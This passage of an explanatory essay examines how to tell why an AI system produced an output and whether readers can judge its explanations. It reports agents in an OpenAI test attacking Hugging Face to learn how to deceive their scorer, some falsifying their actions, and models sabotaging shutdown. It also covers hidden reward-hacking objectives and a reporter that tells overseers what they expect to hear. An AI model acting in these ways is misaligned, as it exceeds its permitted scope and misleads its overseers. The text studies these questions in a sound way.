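Most causes of an output aren't motives. The order of the drug list can cause a recommendation without being the system's reason for making it. The doctor's remark could also have caused the recommendation without any goal of pleasing her, if the system treated her experience with B as medical evidence. The difference matters for later patients, because a system that weighs her remarks as evidence should disagree with her when the patient's record clearly favours A, whereas a system that aims to please her may still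 agree.

### Having a reason and acting for it

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson discussed the difference between having a reason to act and acting for that reason. He held that a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind (Speaks 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believing he can get them there. Either reason would make sense of his trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. Davidson argued that the wish for a haircut must then have caused him to go, while the wish for cream soda did not.

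The system's recommendation could make equal sense in light of the patient's kidneys or the doctor's preference for B, whichever one the system acted on.

An action can also have effects that did not motivate it. In another of Davidson's examples, someone flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Similarly, the system may not have aimed to please the doctor, even though its recommendation pleased her.

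Davidson thought people usually know their own reasons without needing evidence, though they are sometimes wrong. Nobody can assume the same of a language model, because its chain of thought may leave out a hint that changed its answer.

Some philosophers deny that reasons have to be causes. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks several of them have answered Davidson's argument for the causal view, but defends that view with a different argument. People often do what they have reason to do, and this would be a remarkable coincidence if their reasons didn't cause their actions.

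One non-causal answer relies on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose Mary ate asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. She ate it for her health if she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy. The dispute between causal and non-causal views makes little practical difference to the hospital's developer, because on either view a good way to find out why the system recommended B is to remove one of the possible reasons and see whether the recommendation changes.

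### When a goal produces the right action by accident

Davidson also saw that a reason can cause an action without being the reason for it. He imagined a climber holding a man on a rope. She wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening her grip would do that. The thought so unnerves her that her grip loosens and the man falls. Her desire and belief cause her to let go, and letting go gives her what she wanted, but she doesn't do it intentionally. The philosopher Bill Brewer says that her desire and belief give her a reason to let go, but this fact is causally irrelevant to her letting go. Philosophers call such a route from reason to action a deviant causal chain.

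A language model could produce a recommendation in a similar way. Suppose the system aims to please the doctor and writes her a flattering reply so long that it reaches the length limit before naming a drug. The hospital's software then fills in the first drug on its list, which is B. The system's aim led to the recommendation, and the recommendation pleases her, but the system did not choose B because she would like it, and she would have received B even if she had preferred A.

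Several philosophers have tried to exclude such cases by requiring an action to be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who let go on purpose would have moved her hands differently if the rope had been sticky. She would also have stopped if she had noticed that the rope was latched to her hips, since letting go would then achieve nothing. The unnerved climber's grip would have loosened in either case. Harry Frankfurt similarly proposed that something must guide an action while it is happening, as well as start it. Davidson doubted that anyone could fully define the right kind of causal route, but sensitivity is still a useful test.

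### Motive as a pattern in behaviour

People often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour across a great many cases, the system really has those beliefs and desires.

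On Dennett's view, the hospital's system has the goal of pleasing doctors if assuming so reliably predicts what it recommends to them. Nobody has to look inside the network. If Davidson's view applies to networks at all, successful predictions are only evidence of that goal. The system could still lack it if nothing in the network worked like a desire to please doctors and a belief that recommending B would please them.

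Dennett's and Davidson's views can disagree when two goals predict the same behaviour. If the doctor were always right, a system that aimed to please her would recommend the same drugs as one that aimed to give the best advice. Their recommendations would differ in cases where she was wrong. If two goals predicted the same behaviour in every possible case, Dennett would say there was no further fact about which one the system had, while Davidson could still ask which one had caused the recommendation.

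One objection to Dennett's view is that a goal can fit a system's past behaviour but fail to predict what it does in new situations. A defender can answer that the goal has to predict that behaviour too. But the more varied the situations are, the more closely the assumed goal probably has to match whatever produces the behaviour, which brings the two views closer together.

Dennett's test also concerns a general pattern, but the doctor asked about one recommendation. A system that usually aims to please may have recommended B this time because of the kidneys. So even someone who accepts Dennett's view needs evidence about that particular recommendation.

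### Four requirements

These arguments suggest four things that a faithful claim about a system's motive has to establish.

- The system has the goal. Either researchers find a representation of it in the network, or assuming the goal predicts the system's behaviour.
- The goal made a difference to this action.
- The action stops or changes when the system has information that it no longer serves the goal.
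- The evidence excludes other readings, especially that the system was confused, was following instructions or was playing a role.

The first requirement offers a choice to allow for both Davidson's view and Dennett's. The second comes from Davidson's point that one can have a reason without acting for it, and the third excludes accidents like the climber's. The fourth is necessary because a system that only follows orders can behave exactly like one with its own goal.

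The second requirement can be hard to test when a system has two sufficient motives. If protecting the patient's kidneys and pleasing the doctor were each enough for the system to recommend drug B, removing either motive would leave the recommendation unchanged. The developer would have to test the effect of each motive with the other absent, or find patients for whom the two motives support different drugs.

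The third requirement depends on what information the system has, because people also continue with actions that have become pointless. If someone keeps walking to a shop that closed an hour ago, this doesn't show that she had no intention of shopping, unless she knew it was closed.

### Testing for a motive to please the doctor

Suppose the developer runs the system on this patient's record 100 times for each of four versions of the doctor's message. The results might be as follows.

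| What the message says | Runs that recommend B |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the doctor's preference | 50 |
| The doctor has always liked B, and she will read the answer | 80 |
| The doctor has always liked B, but only the pharmacy will read the answer | 54 |
| The doctor has always disliked B, and she will read the answer | 21 |

The doctor's remark that she likes B raises the number of recommendations for it from 50 to 80. A remark that she dislikes B lowers the number, so the system isn't just repeating the name of a drug it has read. When only the pharmacy will read the answer, recommending B can no longer please her, but her remark is no weaker as medical evidence. The number then falls to 54, close enough to 50 that the difference could be chance. If the system had been treating her remark as evidence, the number should have stayed near 80.

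These results would support the claim that the system aims to please her, but other explanations would still be possible. If the hospital's standing instructions tell the system to respect the preferences of any doctor who reads its answers, it may just be following instructions, and the developer should delete that line and repeat the test. If the instructions instead describe the system as a devoted assistant who never contradicts a doctor, it may be playing that role, and the developer should try a neutral description.

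The system might also be confused, for example if it took "always liked drug B" to mean that this patient had done well on B before. But that mistake should have had the same effect when only the pharmacy would read the answer.

The developer could also look in the network for a feature that responds to the doctor's preference, and suppress it. If the number fell from 80 to 50, the feature would be part of what led the system to favour B. But a representation of what the doctor likes is closer to a belief than to a desire, and a system that used her preference as evidence would need one too. To show that the network represents the goal itself, the developer would have to find something that pushes its answers towards whatever the doctor wants, across different doctors and drugs.

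Even if the claim met all four requirements, the doctor would not know for certain why she received this recommendation. Without her remark, the system would still have recommended B in half the runs. She could say that her remark raised the probability of B from 50 to 80 per cent and that a tendency to please best explains the increase. The kidneys may also have influenced the recommendation.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

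In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, on a set of cybersecurity problems. About 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, although an obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers.

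The best evidence for this is that, within hours of starting to communicate with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't found the answer in the intended way. Many were confident that their own task was impossible to solve that way. Agents that believed this would have had little use for more answers, but information about the scorer might have helped them deceive it.

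The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. This doesn't count against the suggested motive, because they hadn't been told this. In Davidson's terms, their reason rested on a false belief. Someone who knew how the test worked but not what the agents believed might have found the attack senseless or attributed it to a different goal.

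METR also had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and label each reason the agents gave. An agent could have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
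| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two labels applied to 97 and 89 of the 100 agents, so at least 86 agents gave both reasons. METR relied on a further classification of each agent's main motive to say which reason they acted on. About 60 per cent were classified as mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted to see other attempts for what they revealed about the scorer.

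Some evidence also suggests that the agents' actions depended on their goals. One agent that coordinated many others hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own test. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it had sent to look found no connection. That would meet the third requirement, but the transcript ends shortly afterwards, so the coordinating agent may only have run out of budget.

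Other agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, in order to gather information for the group. This is hard to explain if each agent only wanted to pass its own test, although some had written that their chances of passing were already close to zero.

The evidence only partly rules out the rival readings. The agents don't seem to have been confused about whether the attack was allowed. METR's AI systems searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Agents in them often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

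The agents weren't following their original instructions, which told them to use only the intended method, but they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate whether this explains their behaviour.

The investigation had other weaknesses. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, though the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests. Most of the evidence comes from chains of thought, which can omit what influenced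 an action.

METR also couldn't question or rerun the main model, which made up about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. With access, investigators could have truthfully told new copies of the model that the scorer checked only the answer. If the copies had then submitted their answers and left other companies alone, that would have been much stronger evidence that uncertainty about the scorer had motivated the attack. METR has a good case that most agents weren't simply after answers, but its 60 per cent figure is only a rough estimate.

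### Resisting shutdown

Researchers can test a suspected motive more thoroughly if they can rerun the model. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like an attempt to preserve themselves. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind re-examined this behaviour in a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each of the following versions 1,000 times.

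| What the researchers told the model | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| To solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown message might come, and that it must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

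The researchers counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply. The other 93 per cent in the first version therefore includes runs in which the model tried to submit its answers early or looked at the shutdown file, as well as attempts at sabotage. The model also sometimes did nothing because it mistakenly thought that was how to accept the shutdown, so the clearer instructions also told it to continue to the next problem.

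The model stopped resisting shutdown once it had finished the problems, as expected if its goal was to finish them. If its main goal had been to stay switched on, it should have kept resisting, most strongly when it faced being wiped. In the version with advance warning, whenever the model failed to comply, it also mentioned completing the task or saving its progress in its reasoning. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the model was unsure which of two conflicting instructions had priority.

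The model may have understood the instruction and given more weight to the maths, so "unsure" may not be quite the right description. Telling a model that it must allow a shutdown is fairly clear, yet it still failed to comply at once in 16 per cent of the runs with that instruction. The Google DeepMind researchers also tried Palisade's own clearer instructions, which removed less of the resistance than theirs did.

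Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. It also links the resistance to completing the task, and reports that the resistance depended on how strongly and clearly the instructions told the model to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey that instruction in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message.

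The experiments don't rule out that Gemini wished to continue existing. It might have a weak wish that it sets aside whenever it gets a plain instruction, as a hungry person may still leave the last slice of cake when asked to. Resistance could also be too rare to show up in 1,000 runs. In a third of the failures without advance warning, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. If it thought the threat wasn't real, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do under a real one.

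Even if these models don't value survival for its own sake, they may resist shutdown because a system trying to finish almost any task has a reason to stay on until the task is done. Some researchers find this reassuring, because developers can tell a model that accepting shutdown matters more than its task. Others are more worried, because the same reasoning would apply to many goals, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might serve one of them.

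### The warning from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that researchers are too quick to find motives in what models write. It examines research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, for example, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

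Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on scheming for often relying on striking anecdotes, lacking proper comparisons, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and using words such as "pretending" or "willing" that the results don't justify. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to some questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

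They also suspect that a frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver between them. They regard this as formally the same as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down, but nobody would see the dessert case as a threat to humanity.

The objection about role-play is harder to answer by adding comparisons. On this view, a model that can take on many characters is like an actor who plays a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The audience can't tell from the character's actions on stage how the actor will behave elsewhere.

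One reply is that a single example can show that a behaviour is possible. Researchers who found that a model would hide an insider trade from its manager in a role-play claimed only that such behaviour was possible. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this caution is admirable, but point out that others then cite the example as evidence for stronger claims.

The comparison with an actor also has limits. An actor's gun fires blanks, whereas a model that plays a criminal while connected to computer systems can do real damage. Knowing whether it was playing a role helps predict what it will do in other situations, but doesn't undo the harm. And if a model played the same role in almost every situation, Dennett would have little reason to deny that the role's goals were the model's own.

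The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the suggestion that models misbehave mainly because researchers write stories that tempt them to. Nobody designed that test to see whether agents would attack another company, and their instructions restricted them to the intended method. However, the test gave many of them impossible tasks, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. As Summerfield and colleagues recommend, METR counted motives across many agents instead of relying on one quotation, but an AI system that tended to side with the agents did most of the counting.

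Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence about scheming because they take the risk seriously. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. The Google DeepMind experiments are close to what they ask for, because the researchers stated a rival explanation and changed the instructions to test it.

### A motive that researchers planted

In all of these cases, nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can check how good the methods are. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other teams to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the experiment. One team trained the model to exploit known errors in a reward model, a network that scores outputs during training, and not to reveal this objective. The other teams, who didn't know the objective, then studied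 the model's behaviour, its internals and samples of its training data.

Several teams correctly identified the model's objective and the particular errors it was exploiting, which shows that people can sometimes discover a model's goal even when the model has learned to conceal it. But their success depended heavily on the training data, and the one team without access to it failed.

If the hospital's system had learned to seek high scores from its reward model, the doctor could easily mistake this for a wish to please her. Suppose the reward model gave high scores both to answers that agreed with the reader and to answers that listed many side effects. The system would agree with the doctor, as if to please her, but it would also list side effects when she had said such lists annoyed her. A developer who knew about both errors in the reward model could test for this, but the doctor would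 have no particular reason to try.

A planted objective may be easier to find than one that emerges in ordinary training, where a system could have several weak goals that vary with the context. The experiment also involved only a few teams and one model, so the team without data may have failed for other reasons. But if training data is as important as it suggests, the hospital is at a serious disadvantage. It can rerun the system with different messages from the doctor, but it can't search its supplier's training data for goals it hasn't thought to test for.

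## Why judging an explanation takes background knowledge

Suppose the doctor knew for certain that the system recommended drug B because it used a combination of six blood values to predict that drug A would fail in this patient. She would still have to decide whether that is a good reason, and she has never heard of the combination.

In *AI Makes Decisions We Don't Understand. That's a Problem* (Xu, 2021), Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the uses of AI into tasks that people do well but slowly, such as labelling photographs, and tasks that they do badly, such as predicting who will be unemployed for a long time. If a program labels a cat as a dog, anyone can see the mistake. But Ghani says people can't tell whether an explanation of an unemployment forecast is correct, because if they understood the matter that well, "we wouldn't need a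 computer to help us solve that problem".

His remark is close to the judgeability claim, that a reader who lacks the system's background knowledge cannot assess even a faithful explanation of its output. The argument for that claim has four steps:

1. Whether a reason supports a conclusion depends on other beliefs.
2. The system's relevant beliefs come from more material than a reader can hold.
3. The explanation cannot pass all of those beliefs on.
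4. So a reader who lacks them cannot judge the explanation, even if it is faithful.

Here, a system "believes" or "knows" something if its weights or context hold information that shapes its outputs. The argument doesn't require the system to have a mind.

### Why reasons depend on other beliefs

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because a physicist needs further assumptions to derive a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of those assumptions could be wrong. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the idea from physics to everything a person believes.

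In the early nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Some of them kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, so astronomers looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan. There was no such planet, and Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Nobody could have known from the observations alone whether to look for another planet or replace the theory.

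Similarly, "the kidneys are weak" supports drug B only if the kidneys clear drug A, a build-up of A would do harm at this dose, the patient's liver can clear B, and B works against this infection. An infection in the bladder could favor drug A, because a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys reaches the bladder.

The claims about quantity are easy to support. No one could read everything a language model learned from, and Suzuki and Wang's theorem implies that an explanation short enough to read can't pass on all the knowledge a capable system has stored. But the conclusion may not follow, because the doctor may not need all of that knowledge.

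### What one explanation is worth to three readers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the reader's knowledge matters. Suppose that before reading the explanation, the reader thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that B is the better drug for this patient. Afterwards the probability should be

posterior = prior × r / (prior × r + 1 − prior)

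where r is how likely the system would be to give this explanation if B were better, divided by how likely it would be to give it if A were better. If r is 1, the posterior stays at 0.5. If r is 1.5, it is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6, and if r is 9, it is 4.5/5, or 0.9.

The reader needs some way to estimate r. Suppose the system recommends B for 200 patients, of whom 100 would do better on B and 100 would do better on A. If the blood pattern reflects the biology of the infection, the system cites it for 90 of the patients who would do better on B and 10 of those who would do better on A. If the pattern is an accident of the records the model learned from, the system cites it for 50 patients in each group.

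The doctor thinks there is a 25% chance that the pattern is real, so she expects to see the explanation for 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60 of the patients who would do better on B, and for 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40 of the others. A specialist who has studied the pattern and knows it is real expects 90 and 10. The patient has no idea which drug the pattern favours, so finds the explanation equally likely either way.

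| Reader | Expected among 100 patients better off on B | Expected among 100 better off on A | r | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doctor | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Specialist | 90 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |

All three read the same faithful sentence, and they differ only because of what they already believed. The explanation could also have counted against the advice. If the specialist knew that the pattern normally goes with successful treatment by drug A, r might be 1/9 and the posterior 0.1.

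In these terms, the judgeability claim is that r is always 1, or very close to it, for a reader who lacks the system's knowledge. This seems too strong, because the doctor learned a little from the explanation without knowing whether the pattern was real.

An explanation that nobody can judge also isn't a reason to reject the advice. If 95% of the system's past recommendations had been right, the patient could start out 95% confident in the advice and would still be 95% confident after reading about the blood values. But the explanation wouldn't help the patient spot the 5% of recommendations that are wrong.

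### The pea and the dollar bill

A reader can fully understand a model's explanation and still not know enough to predict the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Chen and others. A model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. Someone who has read this then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. She knows that the model compares weights, but she also needs to know what weight it assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation leaves out because it wasn't relevant to the first question.

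The doctor would be in the same position if she knew that the system avoided drug A whenever the filtration rate was below 40 and wanted to predict its output for a third drug. She would need to know the system's threshold for that drug.

Predicting an answer and judging it require different knowledge. Suppose the model wrongly believes that a dollar bill weighs 3 grams. A reader has to know about this false belief to predict what the model will say about the bill's weight. But she can judge the answer without knowing anything about the model, by weighing a bill on a sensitive scale and finding that it weighs about 1 gram.

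The argument for the judgeability claim does not account for this difference. To judge an explanation, a reader has to know whether certain things are true, but the reader can learn this from sources other than the system's beliefs. A pharmacist who has never used the system can judge its claim about kidneys because she learned the same facts from a textbook. Readers need the system's background knowledge only when nobody else has it.

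### Knowledge that people cannot check

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls such knowledge inaccessible information. His main example is a model that predicts what a woman, Alice, will say next. People can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may come to represent what she is thinking. But it may have no way of answering a question about her thoughts, and nobody could check its answer if it gave one.

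Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, or if a model that has learned to give checkable information also gives this information. For example, a model trained on forecasts for tomorrow might also make good forecasts for next month. He calls everything else inaccessible, though he notes that some things are easier to check than others. A doctor can easily find out whether a patient is coughing, but it is harder to find out what is happening in the patient's immune system.

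He is particularly concerned about knowledge that resembles intuition. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why, except that such feelings have usually been right. If a system relies on the six blood values in the same way, the most faithful explanation available would be that the pattern is one of many that have predicted well so far.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a paper from August 2026, reviews earlier experiments on whether models have knowledge that they don't express. It concludes that the relevant knowledge is often present before it appears reliably in a model's outputs. In some of these experiments, researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading.

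This knowledge may be easier to reach than it seems. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 600 million weights whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. It did in half of the 1,200 questions. In the other half, a single edit, such as an added "not", meant that the conclusion no longer followed. The model answered "yes" every time, which suggests that it couldn't tell the difference. But a simple classifier trained on the model's activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96 per cent of the time, even for forms of argument absent from the classifier's training data.

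The activations were largely unnecessary. The gap between the model's own final scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions correctly about 89 per cent of the time. "Yes" always scored higher, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Shifting the cut-off between the two answers by a fixed amount raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

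Villuri and colleagues also tested whether the model could track an ant's position through a series of moves. When the paths were long, the classifier did little better than chance, so the model probably hadn't computed the position. Their comparison can therefore help distinguish information that a model has but doesn't express from information it lacks.

These results are encouraging for extracting a system's background knowledge, but they come from small models and yes-or-no questions. The researchers also used known right answers to train the classifier and to confirm that the new cut-off was an improvement. No such answers are available for Alice's thoughts or for a blood pattern that medicine hasn't studied.

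### Overseeing a system that knows more

Christiano argues that looking at all the data a system uses isn't enough for an overseer to keep up with it, because she can see everything the system sees without understanding everything it understands. In his example, an AI system defends a computer network. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network, but a sequence that looks harmless to her could be part of an attack that the system recognises. The doctor is in a similar position, with the same six blood values on her screen as the system has in its context.

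The overseer needs informed oversight, which means having all the information the system has about how good its proposed action is. This requires less than understanding how the whole system works. For instance, Christiano thinks a linear regression, which fits a line to data, probably has no information that the person running it lacks, even though she would find it hard to choose the line by hand.

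Christiano objects to having the overseer reject every action she doesn't understand, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. If an AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow, the overseer has to accept the design on trust or give up its benefits. Similarly, a hospital that ignored every recommendation its doctors couldn't judge would lose the benefits of good blood patterns while avoiding the harm from bad ones. Even an action that the overseer mostly understands may have consequences she doesn't understand.

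Christiano also tried to define when an overseer knows enough. His idea, in plain words, is that one source of answers dominates another if, once you have heard the first source, hearing what the other believes would never change your mind. In the simplest case the condition is

E[X | the overseer estimates x, the system estimates y] = x

where E is your own expectation and X is any quantity you care about, such as the patient's chance of recovery on drug B. Suppose a panel of experts puts that chance at 70 per cent, and you learn that the system's internal estimate is 40. If you still expect 70, and would do so whatever the question and whatever the system believed, the panel dominates the system. If you lower your estimate to 60, you think that the system may know something the panel has missed.

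An overseer is ascription universal if it dominates every system of a certain kind in this way. Because a system may misstate its beliefs or not state them at all, the overseer has to dominate any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the system from its answers, behaviour or internals.

This would solve the problem of oversight, but the definition is unfinished, as Christiano acknowledges. He doesn't say exactly which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable, and whether an overseer dominates a system depends on the beliefs of the person comparing them. The developer might trust the panel over the system while a doctor with different beliefs might not. An overseer might also have to examine how the system came about. If the developer trained it to copy another system's recommendations, the knowledge behind a recommendation may exist only in that other system.

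No one has shown that a real team of people, with or without AI assistance, would meet the condition. Even if the panel did, the doctor would be no better at judging the explanation herself, though she would have someone with better judgement to ask.

### The tampered camera

Another approach is to make the system report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can operate many devices, often in combinations too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many plans, then carries out one whose predicted video people would like.

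Some plans would produce a good video and a bad result. Someone could tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond in place after a thief had taken it. The system can only predict that video correctly if it represents the tampering in some way, but people watching the video would see nothing wrong. Similarly, drug B in the hospital example might lower the patient's fever without curing the infection. A system that selected treatments for a good temperature chart might recommend B, and the chart would look fine.

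Christiano and colleagues point out that one honest answer could prevent the theft. If people asked whether the diamond was still in the vault and the system answered "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked. An honest answer would also help the doctor, who could ask whether B will cure the infection. But she would be trusting the system's answer instead of judging its reasons, so she would need grounds for thinking the system is honest.

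The obvious way to obtain honesty is to add a part to the system that answers questions, which they call the reporter, and train it on simple cases where people know the answers. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well in that training:

- **The direct translator** finds out what the system's predictor has represented about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

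The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training on simple cases could produce either one. If the trainers make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

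A human simulator would be dangerous in the hospital because it might give the doctor the same convincing explanation whether the advice was right or wrong. The explanation would then be no evidence that the advice was right, so r would be 1. If the doctor mistakenly took r to be 9, she would raise her probability that the advice was right from 0.5 to 0.9.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or in understanding why the problem was hard. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a competition that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, but the center's own research has since moved to more basic mathematics.

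By 2026, the centre was working on estimating what a network will do by analysing its structure. Researchers usually estimate how often a network produces some output by running it on random inputs and counting. This works badly for outputs so rare that they may not occur in a million runs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes the centre's conjecture that analysing the network's structure can always give an estimate at least as good as random sampling. The centre calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

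*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until that estimate is acceptably low. The plan optionally includes a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons", which is close to what the doctor wants. The plan is far from complete. ARC has been developing its methods on simple networks with random weights, and launched a public contest to improve those methods. These networks haven't learned anything, so they have no knowledge to elicit.

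Other researchers have tried more direct methods on trained models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second personality within a model to reveal what the model knows, on the theory that this personality can draw directly on the model's internal states. Another method uses activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, but they may need careful training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers gave oracles extra training on activations from models that used a secret word but avoided saying it. This training could make an oracle miss the concept it was supposed to reveal, rather than improve its ability to read such models.

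In most of these experiments, the researchers know the secret, so they can tell whether a method works. None of the experiments provides the guarantee that Christiano and colleagues wanted, which would have to cover cases where people don't know the answer and can't recognise a wrong one.

### Concepts without words

Christiano and colleagues focus on facts that people can easily put into words, such as whether a diamond is in a vault. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people often won't be able to do this, because people and machines each have concepts that the other lacks, and even concepts that seem to match may differ.

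Hewitt and his co-authors give an example from Go of a concept that people lack. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. They suspect that AlphaGo had recognised some general pattern on the board that people had never thought of and still don't understand.

One proposal is to invent new words for AI concepts that differ from human ones. A good new word would be general enough to use often and precise enough to be informative. It would also discourage researchers from assuming they had found a familiar idea. OpenAI once found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". An unfamiliar name would have reminded researchers that the unit's concept probably differs from the human one.

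To show that the approach can work, researchers added new words to a language model without changing its existing weights. One word made the model keep to a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. Both stood for human concepts, so they help people control a model more than understand it. A third word stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, and the researchers could use it to see which kinds of answers the model preferred.

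Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. They reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but should widen as machines overtake them. This is plausible for Go and chess but not inevitable elsewhere, since training on human writing pushes a model toward human concepts.

Another objection is that existing language is enough, because one can always give a longer description. The reply is that this may be true for any concept, but long descriptions are too cumbersome to think with, as if one had to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. This matters to whether outsiders can judge explanations, because it means that the missing vocabulary makes explanations longer and harder to use, but not impossible.

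A new word would also solve only part of the doctor's problem. Suppose researchers named the combination of six blood values the "Leeds pattern". The system could then tell her briefly that the patient has the Leeds pattern, and she could discuss it with colleagues. But she still wouldn't know whether it predicts that drug A will fail. Before she could use the word to judge the system's advice, someone would have to teach her that too, as researchers have taught grandmasters some of a chess program's new concepts.

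### Reasons that a reader can judge alone

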